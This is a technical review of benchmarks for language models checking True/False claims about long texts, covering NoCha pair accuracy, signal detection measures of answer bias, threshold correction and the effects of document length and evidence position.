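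max(0, t + f − 1) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(t, f).

The upper limit holds because a model must judge both claims in a pair correctly to get the pair right, so pair accuracy cannot exceed t or f. The lower limit holds because pair accuracy equals t + f − 1 plus the share of reversed pairs, which can't be negative. For a program that always answers True, t = 1 and f = 0, so both limits are 0.

GPT-4o's pair accuracy could lie between 53.3 and 75.9 percent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's between 38.7 and 55.3 percent. Their actual scores, 55.8 and 41.0 percent, are close to the bottom of these ranges because the models rarely got both claims in a pair wrong.

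Pair accuracy can be estimated from plain accuracy p. With equal numbers of true and false claims, t + f = 2p, so pair accuracy is at least 2p − 1. If reversals are rare, it is only slightly higher. A model that judges 75 percent of single claims correctly should then get a little over 50 percent of pairs right, and one that judges 90 percent correctly should get a little over 80. GPT-4o's pair accuracy of 55.8 percent corresponds to a plain accuracy of 76.7 percent. Both measures describe a model fairly, but comparing one model's plain accuracy with another's pair accuracy is misleading.

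### Scores since 2024

By February 2025 the best score on NoCha was 67.4 percent, from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports this figure and describes a way to improve small open-weight models. AI models condensed 479 public-domain books into summaries and chapter outlines, then wrote pairs of claims from those. Training on 16,000 such claims raised Llama 3.1 8B from 16.5 to 32.2 percent on NoCha, and two other small models also reached about 32 percent.

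On Pham and colleagues' own synthetic test, the same Llama model's score rose from 27.9 to 76.0 percent. They think the synthetic pairs are easier because they cover events important enough to appear in an outline, while human readers also write about small details. A high score on model-written pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on pairs written by readers.

The bounds are also useful for checking published figures. Pham and colleagues write that their trained Qwen model misjudged 37 true and 97 false claims among 1,000 book-level pairs, but they also describe the whole test as 1,000 pairs split evenly between book-level and chapter-level claims, which leaves only 500 at book level. With 500 pairs, the model's book-level pair accuracy would be between 73.2 and 80.6 percent, which is consistent with its 73.9 percent on the whole test. With 1,000 pairs, it would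 be at least 86.6 percent, which is surprisingly far above the overall figure.

Because most of NoCha is private, other researchers tend to use its public sample. Yu and colleagues described that sample in August 2025 as "largely conquered" by language models. But its claims are about classic novels, which Karpinska and colleagues had already said were probably in the models' training data, so a model may know the plots without reading the text in the prompt.

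The sample is still hard for smaller models. In *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 14B a summary of the book and three retrieved passages, and it got 19 percent of the pairs right. After training on questions and claims about other stories, the same model got 49 percent right with the same kind of input. The passages and summary had not improved, so the low first score must have been largely due to how the model used them. All the scores in the study are multiples of 1/63, so the sample apparently has 63 pairs. Each pair would then count for 1.6 points, so small differences in score mean little.

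The 67.4 percent result predates the strongest current models by well over a year, so it doesn't show how well they perform. Most evidence on newer models comes from tests that use questions about long stories instead of paired claims. Guessing adds little to scores on open questions, but those scores can't be compared with pair accuracy.

In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens. The team dropped every question that any of four strong models could answer without the book. Most of the 12 models struggled with the full text, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear exception. On novels that fit in the context window, the Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-4.1 all scored above 64.8 percent, the best score any model achieved by searching the book in steps instead. A manual check found 95 of 100 sampled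 items fully correct, so even a perfect reader would probably score about 95 percent.

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results. It tested seven leading models on summarising a novel's plot, describing its world and reporting how much time passes in the story. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average NoCha book. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on documents of many kinds, up to 256,000 tokens long. Most could use less text than their stated context windows suggest, though the shortfall was smaller for stronger models.

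The most informative recent result comes from *Narrative World Model* (2026), a study of memory systems for long fiction, in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered 176 questions that each required combining several facts from a story. It got all 176 right when it was given only the chapters that contained the evidence. When it was given every chapter up to that point in the story, typically about 80,000 tokens, its score fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of a retrieval system about 10 points short of perfect. A model this strong seems to connect facts easily but still have trouble finding them in a long text. The result may not extend to the hardest NoCha claims, which can't be checked using only a short list of chapters.

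*PRELUDE* is closer to True/False verification because it has two labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with a macro F1 of 65.1, compared with 81.7 for people who judged a subset. That score relied on the model's memory of the novel, because the prompt contained five worked examples but none of the novel's text. With 40 retrieved passages added, the score fell to 60.7. The backstories aren't paired, so pair accuracy can't be calculated. *LC-Eval*, which puts up to five claims about a book into one paragraph, has true and false claims but doesn't pair them either.

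### Limits of the method

Karpinska and colleagues keep the recent books and their claims private, partly because of copyright and partly so that no company can train on them. As a result, outsiders cannot inspect the claims or repeat the scoring. The benchmark also changes over time. The researchers had added about 10 books by the time they published the paper, so early and later scores may not cover the same pairs.

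All the books are in English and all but one are fiction, but scores still varied widely by genre. Together, the six closed models got 56.4 percent of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8 percent for contemporary fiction and 38.8 percent for fantasy and other speculative novels. Length doesn't explain this order, since the contemporary novels were the shortest. The researchers suggest that a model can rely on information from its training when a story takes place in the real world. If so, a company's annual report might be easier than a fantasy novel, but NoCha has no data on that.

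The models judged different sets of books. GPT-4o's 128,000-token window limited it to 617 of the 1,001 pairs, while the Claude models, with 200,000 tokens, could process 937. Every book fit in the two Gemini models' windows, but they refused to label about 48 percent of the claims, probably because of copyright filters. All six closed models labelled the same 354 pairs. On these, pair accuracy ranged from 58.2 percent for GPT-4o to 35.0 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the models ranked in the same order as in the full results. The ranking therefore seems sound for books that fit in the smallest window, but the shared pairs don't show how the models compare on longer ones.

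Good pairs are also expensive. Pham and colleagues report that a human-written claim cost $1.70, against 5 cents for one generated from their outlines. Of the 66 outline-based claims they checked, 83.3 percent were free of errors. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write claims directly from the full text of a book, at 7 cents each, only 26.9 percent of the 52 they checked were free of errors. One of these supposedly false claims was that the heroine, Anne, turned down three suitors at college because she didn't love them. This is arguably true, because she either didn't love them or didn't yet know that she did, so a model that answered True would have lost the point for a defensible reading.

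## Preference for one answer over the other

When GPT-4 Turbo gave both claims in a NoCha pair the same verdict, it usually called them both False, while Claude 3 Opus usually called them both True. Signal detection theory, which comes from psychological experiments on perception, separates this kind of bias from discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

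The theory assumes that a single number can express how much evidence the model has that a claim is true. True claims tend to get higher numbers than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The model answers True whenever the number is above a threshold. Discrimination depends on how far apart the groups are, and answer bias depends on where the threshold lies between them. With an answer-only prompt, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" can serve as the evidence, and greedy decoding puts the threshold at zero.

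Two rates are enough to estimate both properties. Let H be the share of true claims that the model calls True, and F the share of false claims that it calls True. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity d′ and the criterion c are then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

A d′ of 0 means the model answers True equally often for true and false claims. A positive c means it leans towards False, and a negative c means it leans towards True.

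On NoCha, GPT-4 Turbo had an H of 0.572 and an F of 0.212. The z values are 0.18 and −0.80, so d′ is about 0.98 and c is about +0.31. Claude 3 Opus had an H of 0.822 and an F of 0.353. Its z values are 0.92 and −0.38, so d′ is about 1.30 and c is about −0.27. Claude 3 Opus distinguished true claims from false ones better, and the two models favored opposite answers by similar amounts.

A model that seldom gives a particular verdict tends to be more reliable when it does. GPT-4 Turbo's True verdicts were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for Claude 3 Opus, although Claude 3 Opus performed better overall. GPT-4 Turbo's False verdicts were right only 65 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude 3 Opus.

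One weakness of the formulas is that z is infinite at 0 and 1, so a model that calls every true claim True has no finite d′. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the same formulas to refusals of unsafe requests, avoids this with a log-linear correction. The correction usually adds 0.5 to the number of True verdicts and 1 to the number of claims, which turns 50 out of 50 into 50.5 out of 51.

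Second, the formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out for both groups. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small models answering trivia questions, using the probability of each answer as the evidence, and found a clearly wider spread for correct answers than for wrong ones. Correct answers are not the same thing as true claims, so the size of the difference may not carry over. But if the spreads differ, moving the threshold changes d′ even when the model's ability to separate the two groups stays the same. Because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have such different thresholds, the gap in d′ between them is less certain than the formula suggests.

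Experiments provide good evidence that sensitivity and the criterion can change separately. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was wise in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They shifted the criterion by adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, then trained four models to imitate their own shifted versions. The criterion moved in all four, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training models on the correct answers raised sensitivity but also moved the criterion.

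### The competence floor

Answer bias can be much stronger than in those two NoCha results. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 English prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One prompt states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is true that he will probably be there. The prompts are only a few sentences long, so models don't need to search for anything. The researchers turned off reasoning wherever a model allowed it and scored the first word of the answer.

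Their main measure is the competence floor, the lower of two accuracies:

floor = min(accuracy when Yes is correct, accuracy when No is correct).

A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and coin flips have a floor of 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B had an overall accuracy of 54.8 percent, but its floor was only 0.095 because it answered Yes to almost everything. Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5.

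The table shows six of the models. The d′ and c values are calculated from the two accuracies, and a positive c means the model leans towards No.

| Model | Right when Yes is correct | Right when No is correct | Floor | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 87.1% | 0.675 | 1.58 | +0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.3% | 64.2% | 0.642 | 1.01 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.0% | 81.6% | 0.570 | 1.08 | +0.36 |
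| Gemma 3 12B | 51.8% | 53.5% | 0.518 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45.5% | 79.9% | 0.455 | 0.72 | +0.47 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 93.8% | 9.5% | 0.095 | 0.22 | −1.42 |

Gemma 3 12B is one of the nine models above the chance line, but it did little better than guessing. GPT-5.4 mini was far better at telling true claims from false ones, but it fell below the line because it favoured No. A low floor is a useful warning that overall accuracy may be misleading, but it doesn't show whether the cause is bias towards one answer or poor discrimination. The summary "only 9 of 29 above chance" therefore makes the models look somewhat worse at the task than they were.

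Some of the benchmark's answers are also open to dispute. When Hasan and colleagues removed the two kinds of inference that a competent reasoner might most easily contest, the count stayed at nine. The results show that a strong preference for one answer can arise without a long document, but they don't measure how strong it would be with one.

### Agreement, disagreement and the word "No"

Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias, using 37,975 variants of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void. The yes/no version asks whether the clause is valid, so "No" means the same as "void".

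In English, the models shifted toward "No" when neutral questions were reworded as yes/no questions. GPT-4o chose the second option for 1,265 of 3,394 neutral questions but answered "No" to 2,145 of the yes/no versions. The other four models also answered "No" more often than they had chosen the second option, with increases of 31 to 203 percent. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

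Braun concludes that the models favour the word "No" whatever it means. The main evidence is a version that asks whether the model *disagrees* that the clause is valid. Four of the five models answered "No" more often in this version than they had chosen "void" in the neutral one. But "No" now means that the clause is valid, so the natural comparison is with how often they had chosen "valid". GPT-4o chose "valid", the first option, 2,129 times in the neutral version and answered "No" only 1,476 times in this one. All five models answered "No" less often than they had chosen "valid". The figures fit a tendency to reject the suggested answer at least as well as a preference for the word "No". They would also fit a preference for the first option listed in the neutral version.

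Dong and colleagues more cleanly separated a preference for the word "No" from caution about using a tool. They asked their tool question in its ordinary form and in reversed forms such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "No" favours using the tool. If t is the model's real threshold and b is its preference for the word "No", the measured threshold is t + b in the ordinary form and t − b in the reversed form. Half the sum of the two measured thresholds is t, and half their difference is b. The preference for "No" accounted for most of the apparent caution in 4 of the 16 models tested this way, while the other 12 remained cautious after it was removed.

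Models seem to lean more towards "No" when they don't know the answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes/no questions with versions that offered two full statements to choose from. They tested four models on seven datasets and sorted the questions by whether each model already knew the answer. When the model didn't know the answer, the yes/no form produced the stronger negative lean in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Supplying the relevant passage reduced the lean but did not remove it. A model that fails to find the right page of a novel may also answer False for this reason, which could contribute to a drift towards False in longer documents.

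### Negated questions

Hasan and colleagues also compared two ways of negating a question. "Is it incorrect that Savir will probably be there?" and "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" have the same answer if both are read literally. Across all models, accuracy was 52.3 percent with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6 percent with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5 to 17.5 percent, and Gemma 4 12B had the largest drop, 63.9 points.

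A preference for "Yes" cannot explain scores this low. "Yes" was the correct answer for 4 of the 15 question templates in these negated forms, so always answering "Yes" would have scored about 27 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.8 percent and answered "Yes" 66.4 percent of the time. It therefore said "Yes" to about 81 percent of the questions where "No" was correct, and to only 26 percent of those where "Yes" was correct. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that bias can't produce such a pattern because it shifts the threshold for all items alike, so it cannot reverse their order.

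The models probably read "Is it not correct that…?" as "Isn't it correct that…?", to which the answer is "Yes" when the statement is right. Many people would do the same, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity. The 64-point gap is therefore better evidence of a problem with the wording than of a problem with the models' logic. A plain statement followed by a choice between True and False, as in the NoCha prompt, avoids this ambiguity.

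### Letters instead of words

A prompt can avoid the words "Yes" and "No" by offering lettered options. Song, Yu and Yoon found that this usually reduced the lean towards negative answers in three of their four models. But the letters can also introduce a bias. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) asked four open models whether statements were true, with A meaning True and B meaning False. Swapping the letters changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23.2 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 19.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.0 for Gemma 2 9B.

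Their remedy is to choose at random, for each question, whether A means True or False. A preference for A then favours True about half the time and False the other half, so it largely cancels out over a large test, but not for any single claim. A user who needs one verdict can ask twice, with the letters swapped, and average the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the model gives True a probability of 80 percent when A stands for True and 57 percent when B does. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.28, and their average, 0.83, corresponds to a probability of about 70 percent. This removes a letter preference that adds a constant amount to the log-odds of A, but it requires a second request.

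Swapping letters also does not remove any preference for the verdict itself. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured the components of yes/no bias separately in ten leading models, using 1.35 million answers about moral dilemmas. The experiment varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which option came first, and which label stood for which answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a total yes/no bias of −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the order of the options. The model had almost no preference for either verdict.

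With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased on the same yes/no comparison, at −0.08, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42, whichever label stood for it. A test that only swapped words or letters would have missed this bias. These numbers come from moral dilemmas, which have no answer key, so they may not apply to claims that a document's text can settle. Comparing the model's error rates on claims known to be true and claims known to be false would test for the bias directly.

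### Correcting the threshold

If a program can read the probabilities of "True" and "False", it can correct a model's bias toward one answer without retraining the model. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced an early method for GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use*. They found that a prompt whose last example was negative could lead the model to make mostly negative predictions, even when most of the examples were positive. To measure the bias, they replaced the text to classify with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should rate "N/A" as 50 percent positive and 50 percent negative, but with one prompt GPT-3 rated it 61.8 percent positive.

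The correction divides each answer's probability by the probability it gets for the empty input. Suppose the empty input gives 70 percent for True and 30 percent for False, and a real claim gets 62 and 38 percent. The corrected scores are

True: 0.62 / 0.70 = 0.89,

False: 0.38 / 0.30 = 1.27.

Rescaled to add up to 100 percent, the scores are 41 percent for True and 59 percent for False, so the verdict changes from True to False. With two answers, this is the same as raising the threshold for True from 50 to 70 percent. The method improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models of the time.

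In claim verification, unlike sentiment classification, False is arguably the correct verdict on the claim "N/A" if the instruction is to call every unsupported claim False. A model that follows the instruction would then look biased, and the correction would push its other verdicts towards True. It is safer to set the threshold using claims with known labels, ideally minimal pairs about similar documents. In one of Zhao and colleagues' sentiment examples, the default threshold of 50 percent produced many false positives, while a threshold of 68 percent gave an accuracy of 94 percent.

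Some providers let users add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. Plaud and colleagues show how to use this setting to move the threshold, so the program doesn't need access to the probabilities. To make the model answer True only when the probability of True is at least t, the user adds −ln(t / (1 − t)) to the logit of "True". For a threshold of 70 percent, the constant is −0.85. The method requires greedy decoding and a reply limited to the two answer tokens. Changing the temperature doesn't have the same effect, because it never changes which of the two logits is larger.

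A neutral threshold isn't always best. If 90 percent of the sentences in a typical summary are correct, a checker should need less evidence to accept a sentence than to reject it. In principle, telling the model that 90 percent are correct, rather than half, should raise its log-odds of True by ln 9, about 2.2. Laubrock tested how models respond to stated rates when judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, adjusted too little, and most of the trained versions adjusted too much. Setting the threshold from labelled examples is probably more reliable than stating the rate in the prompt.

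Changing the threshold cannot improve discrimination. Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability of True to the true claim in one pair and 80 percent to the false claim, while in another pair it assigns 40 and 20 percent. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but a threshold that separates the first pair labels both claims in the second pair False. If the false claim in a pair gets the higher probability, no threshold can classify both claims correctly.

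Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned clearly towards False on NoCha, with a d′ of about 1.11 and a c of about +0.42. Under the equal-spread assumption, correcting this lean with a neutral threshold would raise its accuracy on single claims from 69.4 to about 71 percent. If it still reversed about 2 percent of pairs, its pair accuracy would rise from 41 to about 44 percent, well below GPT-4o's 55.8 percent. Most of its same-verdict pairs therefore reflect a failure to distinguish the two claims, even though the lean determined which verdict they usually got.

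Further training can improve a model's ability to tell true statements from false ones, sometimes without giving it new information. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open base models as they processed true and false statements, some of them negated. The classifiers identified the true statements almost perfectly, but several of the models did not use this information in their answers. After training as assistants, the same models answered much better.

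## How document length changes the verdict

A longer document gives the model more text to search and can put the evidence where the model uses it less well, such as in the middle. Length may also make the verdict less accurate by itself, even when the model has found all the evidence it needs. In ordinary use, these three effects occur together. For example, a model checking a claim about chapter 12 of a novel is also given forty other chapters, and the relevant page is far from both ends of the prompt. To separate the effects, researchers keep the claim and its evidence fixed and change only the surrounding text.

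### Two facts in up to 3,000 tokens

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, used True/False questions that each require combining exactly two facts. In one example, a paragraph says that John's living room has a marble floor, another says that Ethan Washington is in John's living room, and the question is whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room. The people are invented, so a model can't know the answer from its training.

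The FLenQA dataset has 300 basic questions of this kind, half of them with the answer True. GPT-4 expanded each fact into a paragraph of about 125 tokens without adding information, and the researchers checked the results. The two paragraphs and the question total about 250 tokens. The researchers then added text to create versions of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and gave every version to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B. Mean accuracy fell from 0.92 at the shortest length to 0.68 at 3,000 tokens, or about five printed pages.

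They also varied the added text and the placement of the two key paragraphs, which helps to show where the loss came from.

| Added text and placement | What the model has to do | Effect of more length |
|---|---|---|
| Further copies of the two key paragraphs | Combine two facts that appear everywhere | Accuracy fell for all five models, though less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than with irrelevant text |
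| Irrelevant text around the key paragraphs, which stay side by side | Find one place, then combine | Accuracy fell clearly beyond 500 tokens, and was often highest with the key paragraphs at the end |
| Irrelevant text before, between and after the key paragraphs | Find two places, then combine | Accuracy fell very steeply |

The result with copies suggests that finding the evidence was not the only difficulty, because at 3,000 tokens the text contains only the facts, each repeated about a dozen times. Such a document is very strange, though, and that may explain some of the loss.

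The type of irrelevant text also mattered. For most models, passages from novels hurt performance more than paragraphs from other FLenQA questions did. Levy and colleagues had expected the novels to be easy to ignore and the FLenQA paragraphs to be more confusing.

On the FLenQA texts, the models predicted the next word better as the input grew, but their True/False accuracy fell. The correlation between the two measures was −0.95. Developers at the time often cited next-word prediction as proof that a model used its whole input.

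### How the answers went wrong

Four kinds of failure became more common as documents got longer. In one, some models declined to answer, often saying that the text did not contain enough information, although the prompt allowed only True or False. Levy and colleagues counted these replies as errors, so part of the fall to 0.68 comes from missing verdicts, which a user might well prefer to wrong ones.

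Some models also answered "False" more often as documents got longer. The correct answer was "True" for half the questions at every length, so this increase can only be answer bias.

The other two failures appeared when the prompt asked for reasoning steps before the answer. With longer inputs, most models more often gave the answer before the steps, so the steps could no longer affect it. Replies that answered first had 3.6 times the odds of being wrong compared with replies that reasoned first. Odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, so errors were less than 3.6 times as common. For example, if 20 percent of the replies that reasoned first were wrong, their odds of error would be 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.9, or an error rate of 47 percent.

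Finally, the written steps more often left out one or both of the facts needed. Incomplete replies had 3.1 times the odds of an error. The researchers measured completeness by searching each reply for the two key sentences word for word, so a correct paraphrase would count as an omission.

Both ratios describe associations. Long inputs made both errors and these habits more common, and the statistical test did not adjust for length, so the habits may partly be symptoms of whatever else went wrong in long inputs. Of the two habits, omitting facts is the more plausible cause of errors, because a model can't reason from a fact it hasn't located.

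### What later scores on the same test settle

By 2025, small models trained to reason before answering got nearly all the 3,000-token questions right. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, got 82.0 percent right. Two versions of it with further training in reasoning got 97.7 and 97.9 percent, and OpenAI's o3-mini got 96.8 percent. GPT-4o, which does not reason first unless asked, got 90.8 percent. The reasoning models did about equally well wherever the two facts were, while the ordinary models still did worst when the facts were separated.

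The three Phi-4 models share the same base, so the comparison is strong evidence that training in reasoning helped and that 3,000 tokens is not an inherent limit for a model of that size. Any drift towards False must also be small at these scores, because a model that gets 97.7 percent right when half the answers are True can have rejected at most 4.6 percent of the true claims.

But 3,000 tokens is about 2 percent of an average NoCha book. FLenQA's facts are also unusually easy to recognise, since each one opens a paragraph that repeats it. A novel may mention a fact once, in passing, under a different name. The questions had also been public since 2024, so later models could have been trained on them. The 2025 scores show that models can combine two plain facts in a short text, but verifying most claims about a book requires more.

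### Where the evidence lies

Bernardelle and colleagues measured the effect of position in more detail, using claims labelled as supported or refuted from three fact-checking datasets: about 4,000 each from HOVER and FEVEROUS, and 907 from ClimateFEVER. The researchers joined the evidence for each claim into one block and hid it in filler text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. They put the block at 11 evenly spaced positions, from start to end, in prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Five open models judged the claims in all 44 arrangements.

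They also ran each model on the claim alone and on the claim with its evidence but no filler. Given only the claim, the models were right 53 to 64 percent of the time on HOVER, 61 to 64 percent on FEVEROUS and 72 to 83 percent on ClimateFEVER. A correct verdict in these datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model used the text. Adding the evidence raised accuracy by at most 10 points on HOVER but by 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS, so FEVEROUS is the most informative of the three for studying how models use a text.

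The table gives accuracy on FEVEROUS for three of the models. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest accuracy across the four prompt lengths.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence, no filler | Evidence at the start | Evidence halfway | Evidence at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 82% | 69–75% | 52–63% | 67–76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64% | 82% | 80–84% | 76–83% | 70–81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 82% | 83–84% | 71–83% | 79–82% |

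Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was at either end of the document than in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". With the evidence halfway through, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell to 52 percent at the worst document length. That is about what it would have scored by giving every claim the same verdict, and 10 points lower than its accuracy with no text. So besides hiding the evidence, the filler seems to have kept the model from using what it had learned in training, perhaps because the model judged the claim by a text about llamas.

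Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy depended on both the length of the prompt and the position of the evidence. In 2,000-token prompts, it scored 82 to 84 percent at nine of the 11 positions, so position hardly mattered. In 8,000-token prompts, it scored 64 percent when the evidence was 70 percent of the way through. On ClimateFEVER, the same model scored 83 percent from the claim alone, but only 44 percent in 8,000-token prompts with the evidence 80 percent of the way through.

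Accuracy did not always fall as documents got longer. Both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. With the evidence halfway through, Qwen3 32B scored 76 percent at 4,000 tokens and 83 percent at 16,000. The researchers suggest that the dip reflects how these models were trained or how they spread their attention at particular lengths, but they tested neither idea. Repeating the experiment with a different filler would at least show whether the dip comes from the models or from the llama text used as filler.

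The filler is the main weakness of the study. In real use, the text around the evidence is usually about the same people and events, and may contain sentences that nearly match the claim. That ought to make the task harder, though Levy and colleagues' result with novels is a reason not to assume so. Keeping the evidence in one block certainly made the task easier than checking a claim whose evidence is spread across chapters.

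### Length with nothing to search

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove search from their tasks. The tasks were arithmetic, exam questions and programming rather than True/False claims, but the method is directly relevant to whether length alone harms performance.

Researchers asked language models to recite the relevant text word for word. Llama 3.1 8B could do this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions that had been padded to 30,000 tokens with essays, as many as it could recite from the short versions. Although it could still locate the information, its accuracy on the padded questions was 24.2 percent lower.

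The essays might have been distracting, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, but performance still dropped. They then masked the filler so that the model processed only the evidence and the question. The only remaining difference from the short version was that the evidence and the question were positioned 30,000 tokens apart. Llama's accuracy fell from 62.8 to 41.7 percent on the exam questions and from 97 to 47 percent on adding three numbers from a list.

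The masking experiment doesn't rule out the distance between the evidence and the question as a cause. In another version, the researchers kept that distance constant by putting the blank spaces first and the evidence and question together at the end. Performance still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral 7B. The spaces themselves might have interfered here, but length is a simpler explanation for both results than distance in one experiment and blank spaces in the other.

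The effect of length alone on stronger models is less clear. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the exam questions, 7 points on school mathematics and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. But the Claude model in the test lost 68 points on the exam questions, falling to about 15 percent. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25 percent, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. Length alone does seem to harm small open models. Most of the commercial models' scores fell too, but the size of the drop varied widely with the model and the task. Nobody has run the masked version on a whole novel, and it requires access to a model's internals, which the commercial providers don't give.

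### One story or the whole collection

Four of the NoCha books are short story collections, which let Karpinska and colleagues test the effect of document length. They gave a model the same pairs of claims twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the entire collection, about 129,000 tokens. Because the claims were identical, their difficulty can't explain any difference in the results.

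Claude 3 Opus lost as much as 44.5 points of pair accuracy when given the collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o lost less, but still a substantial amount. The two Gemini 1.5 models were fairly robust, but they refused to process two of the collections, so their result covers only half the books.

This is better evidence about real documents than text about llamas, because the surrounding stories are by the same author and in a similar style. But it can't separate the three effects, because the collection gives the model more to search, moves the story away from the ends of the prompt, and makes the prompt longer. The model may also mix up characters from different stories. The 44.5-point drop is the largest the researchers report, not a typical one.

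None of the models did really well even with a single story, so some of NoCha's difficulty has nothing to do with length. Karpinska and colleagues also could not establish that claims about longer novels are harder than claims about shorter ones. Each novel comes with different claims, and those differences can easily affect difficulty more than length does.

### Beyond 100,000 tokens

Tests published in 2026 use much longer inputs, but few of them use True/False claims. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens, with tasks that included finding passages, combining scattered facts and understanding software. Each model received one overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to 1 million. The second score was 24.3 percent lower on average. The drop was 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5 percent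 for GLM-4.7 with reasoning off.

Retrieval scores fell most as inputs grew longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score up to 128,000 tokens, but its retrieval score fell from 85.0 to 49.7 when the range extended to 1 million. It stayed above 98 on a task that required learning a classification from examples in the prompt, and many models also lost little on software tasks. A length limit measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the limit on another. This applies to the 64,000-token limit beyond which Hamilton and colleagues found no stable understanding of novels.

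The ATLAS score up to 1 million tokens gives about half its weight to lengths between 512,000 and 1 million, so it is a poor guide to performance on a document of 200,000 tokens. When an input was too long for a model's context window, the software cut out the middle. Some of the measured decline therefore occurred because the model never received the full text.

Models that reason before answering generally lost less performance on longer documents. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models tested lost less than 25 percent, while losses among the models without reasoning ranged from 19.8 to 60.5 percent. Huang and colleagues point out that the two groups also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the cause.

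In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, tested models on text closer to the length of a book. Roig generated the documents from a database so that the right answer to every question was known in advance. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median drop in score among 26 open-weight models was 10.4 points. For the 11 models that could also take 200,000 tokens, the average drop between 32,000 and 200,000 was 23.9 points. GLM 4.6 dropped from 93 percent at 32,000 tokens to 86 percent at 128,000, then fell sharply to 38 percent at 200,000.

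*VELC-Bench*, by Dilmegani at the analyst firm AIMultiple, tests actual claim checking at these lengths. It uses 50 true and 50 false claims about financial figures from transcripts of company earnings calls, and the figure in each false claim is 8 to 25 percent off. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 checked the claims against 850,000 tokens of text, confirming 90 percent of the true ones and rejecting 94 percent of the false ones. But it received the text as a file and used search tools, so the scores don't show how well it would do by reading the whole text in its context window. Figures in earnings calls are also easy to find by search.

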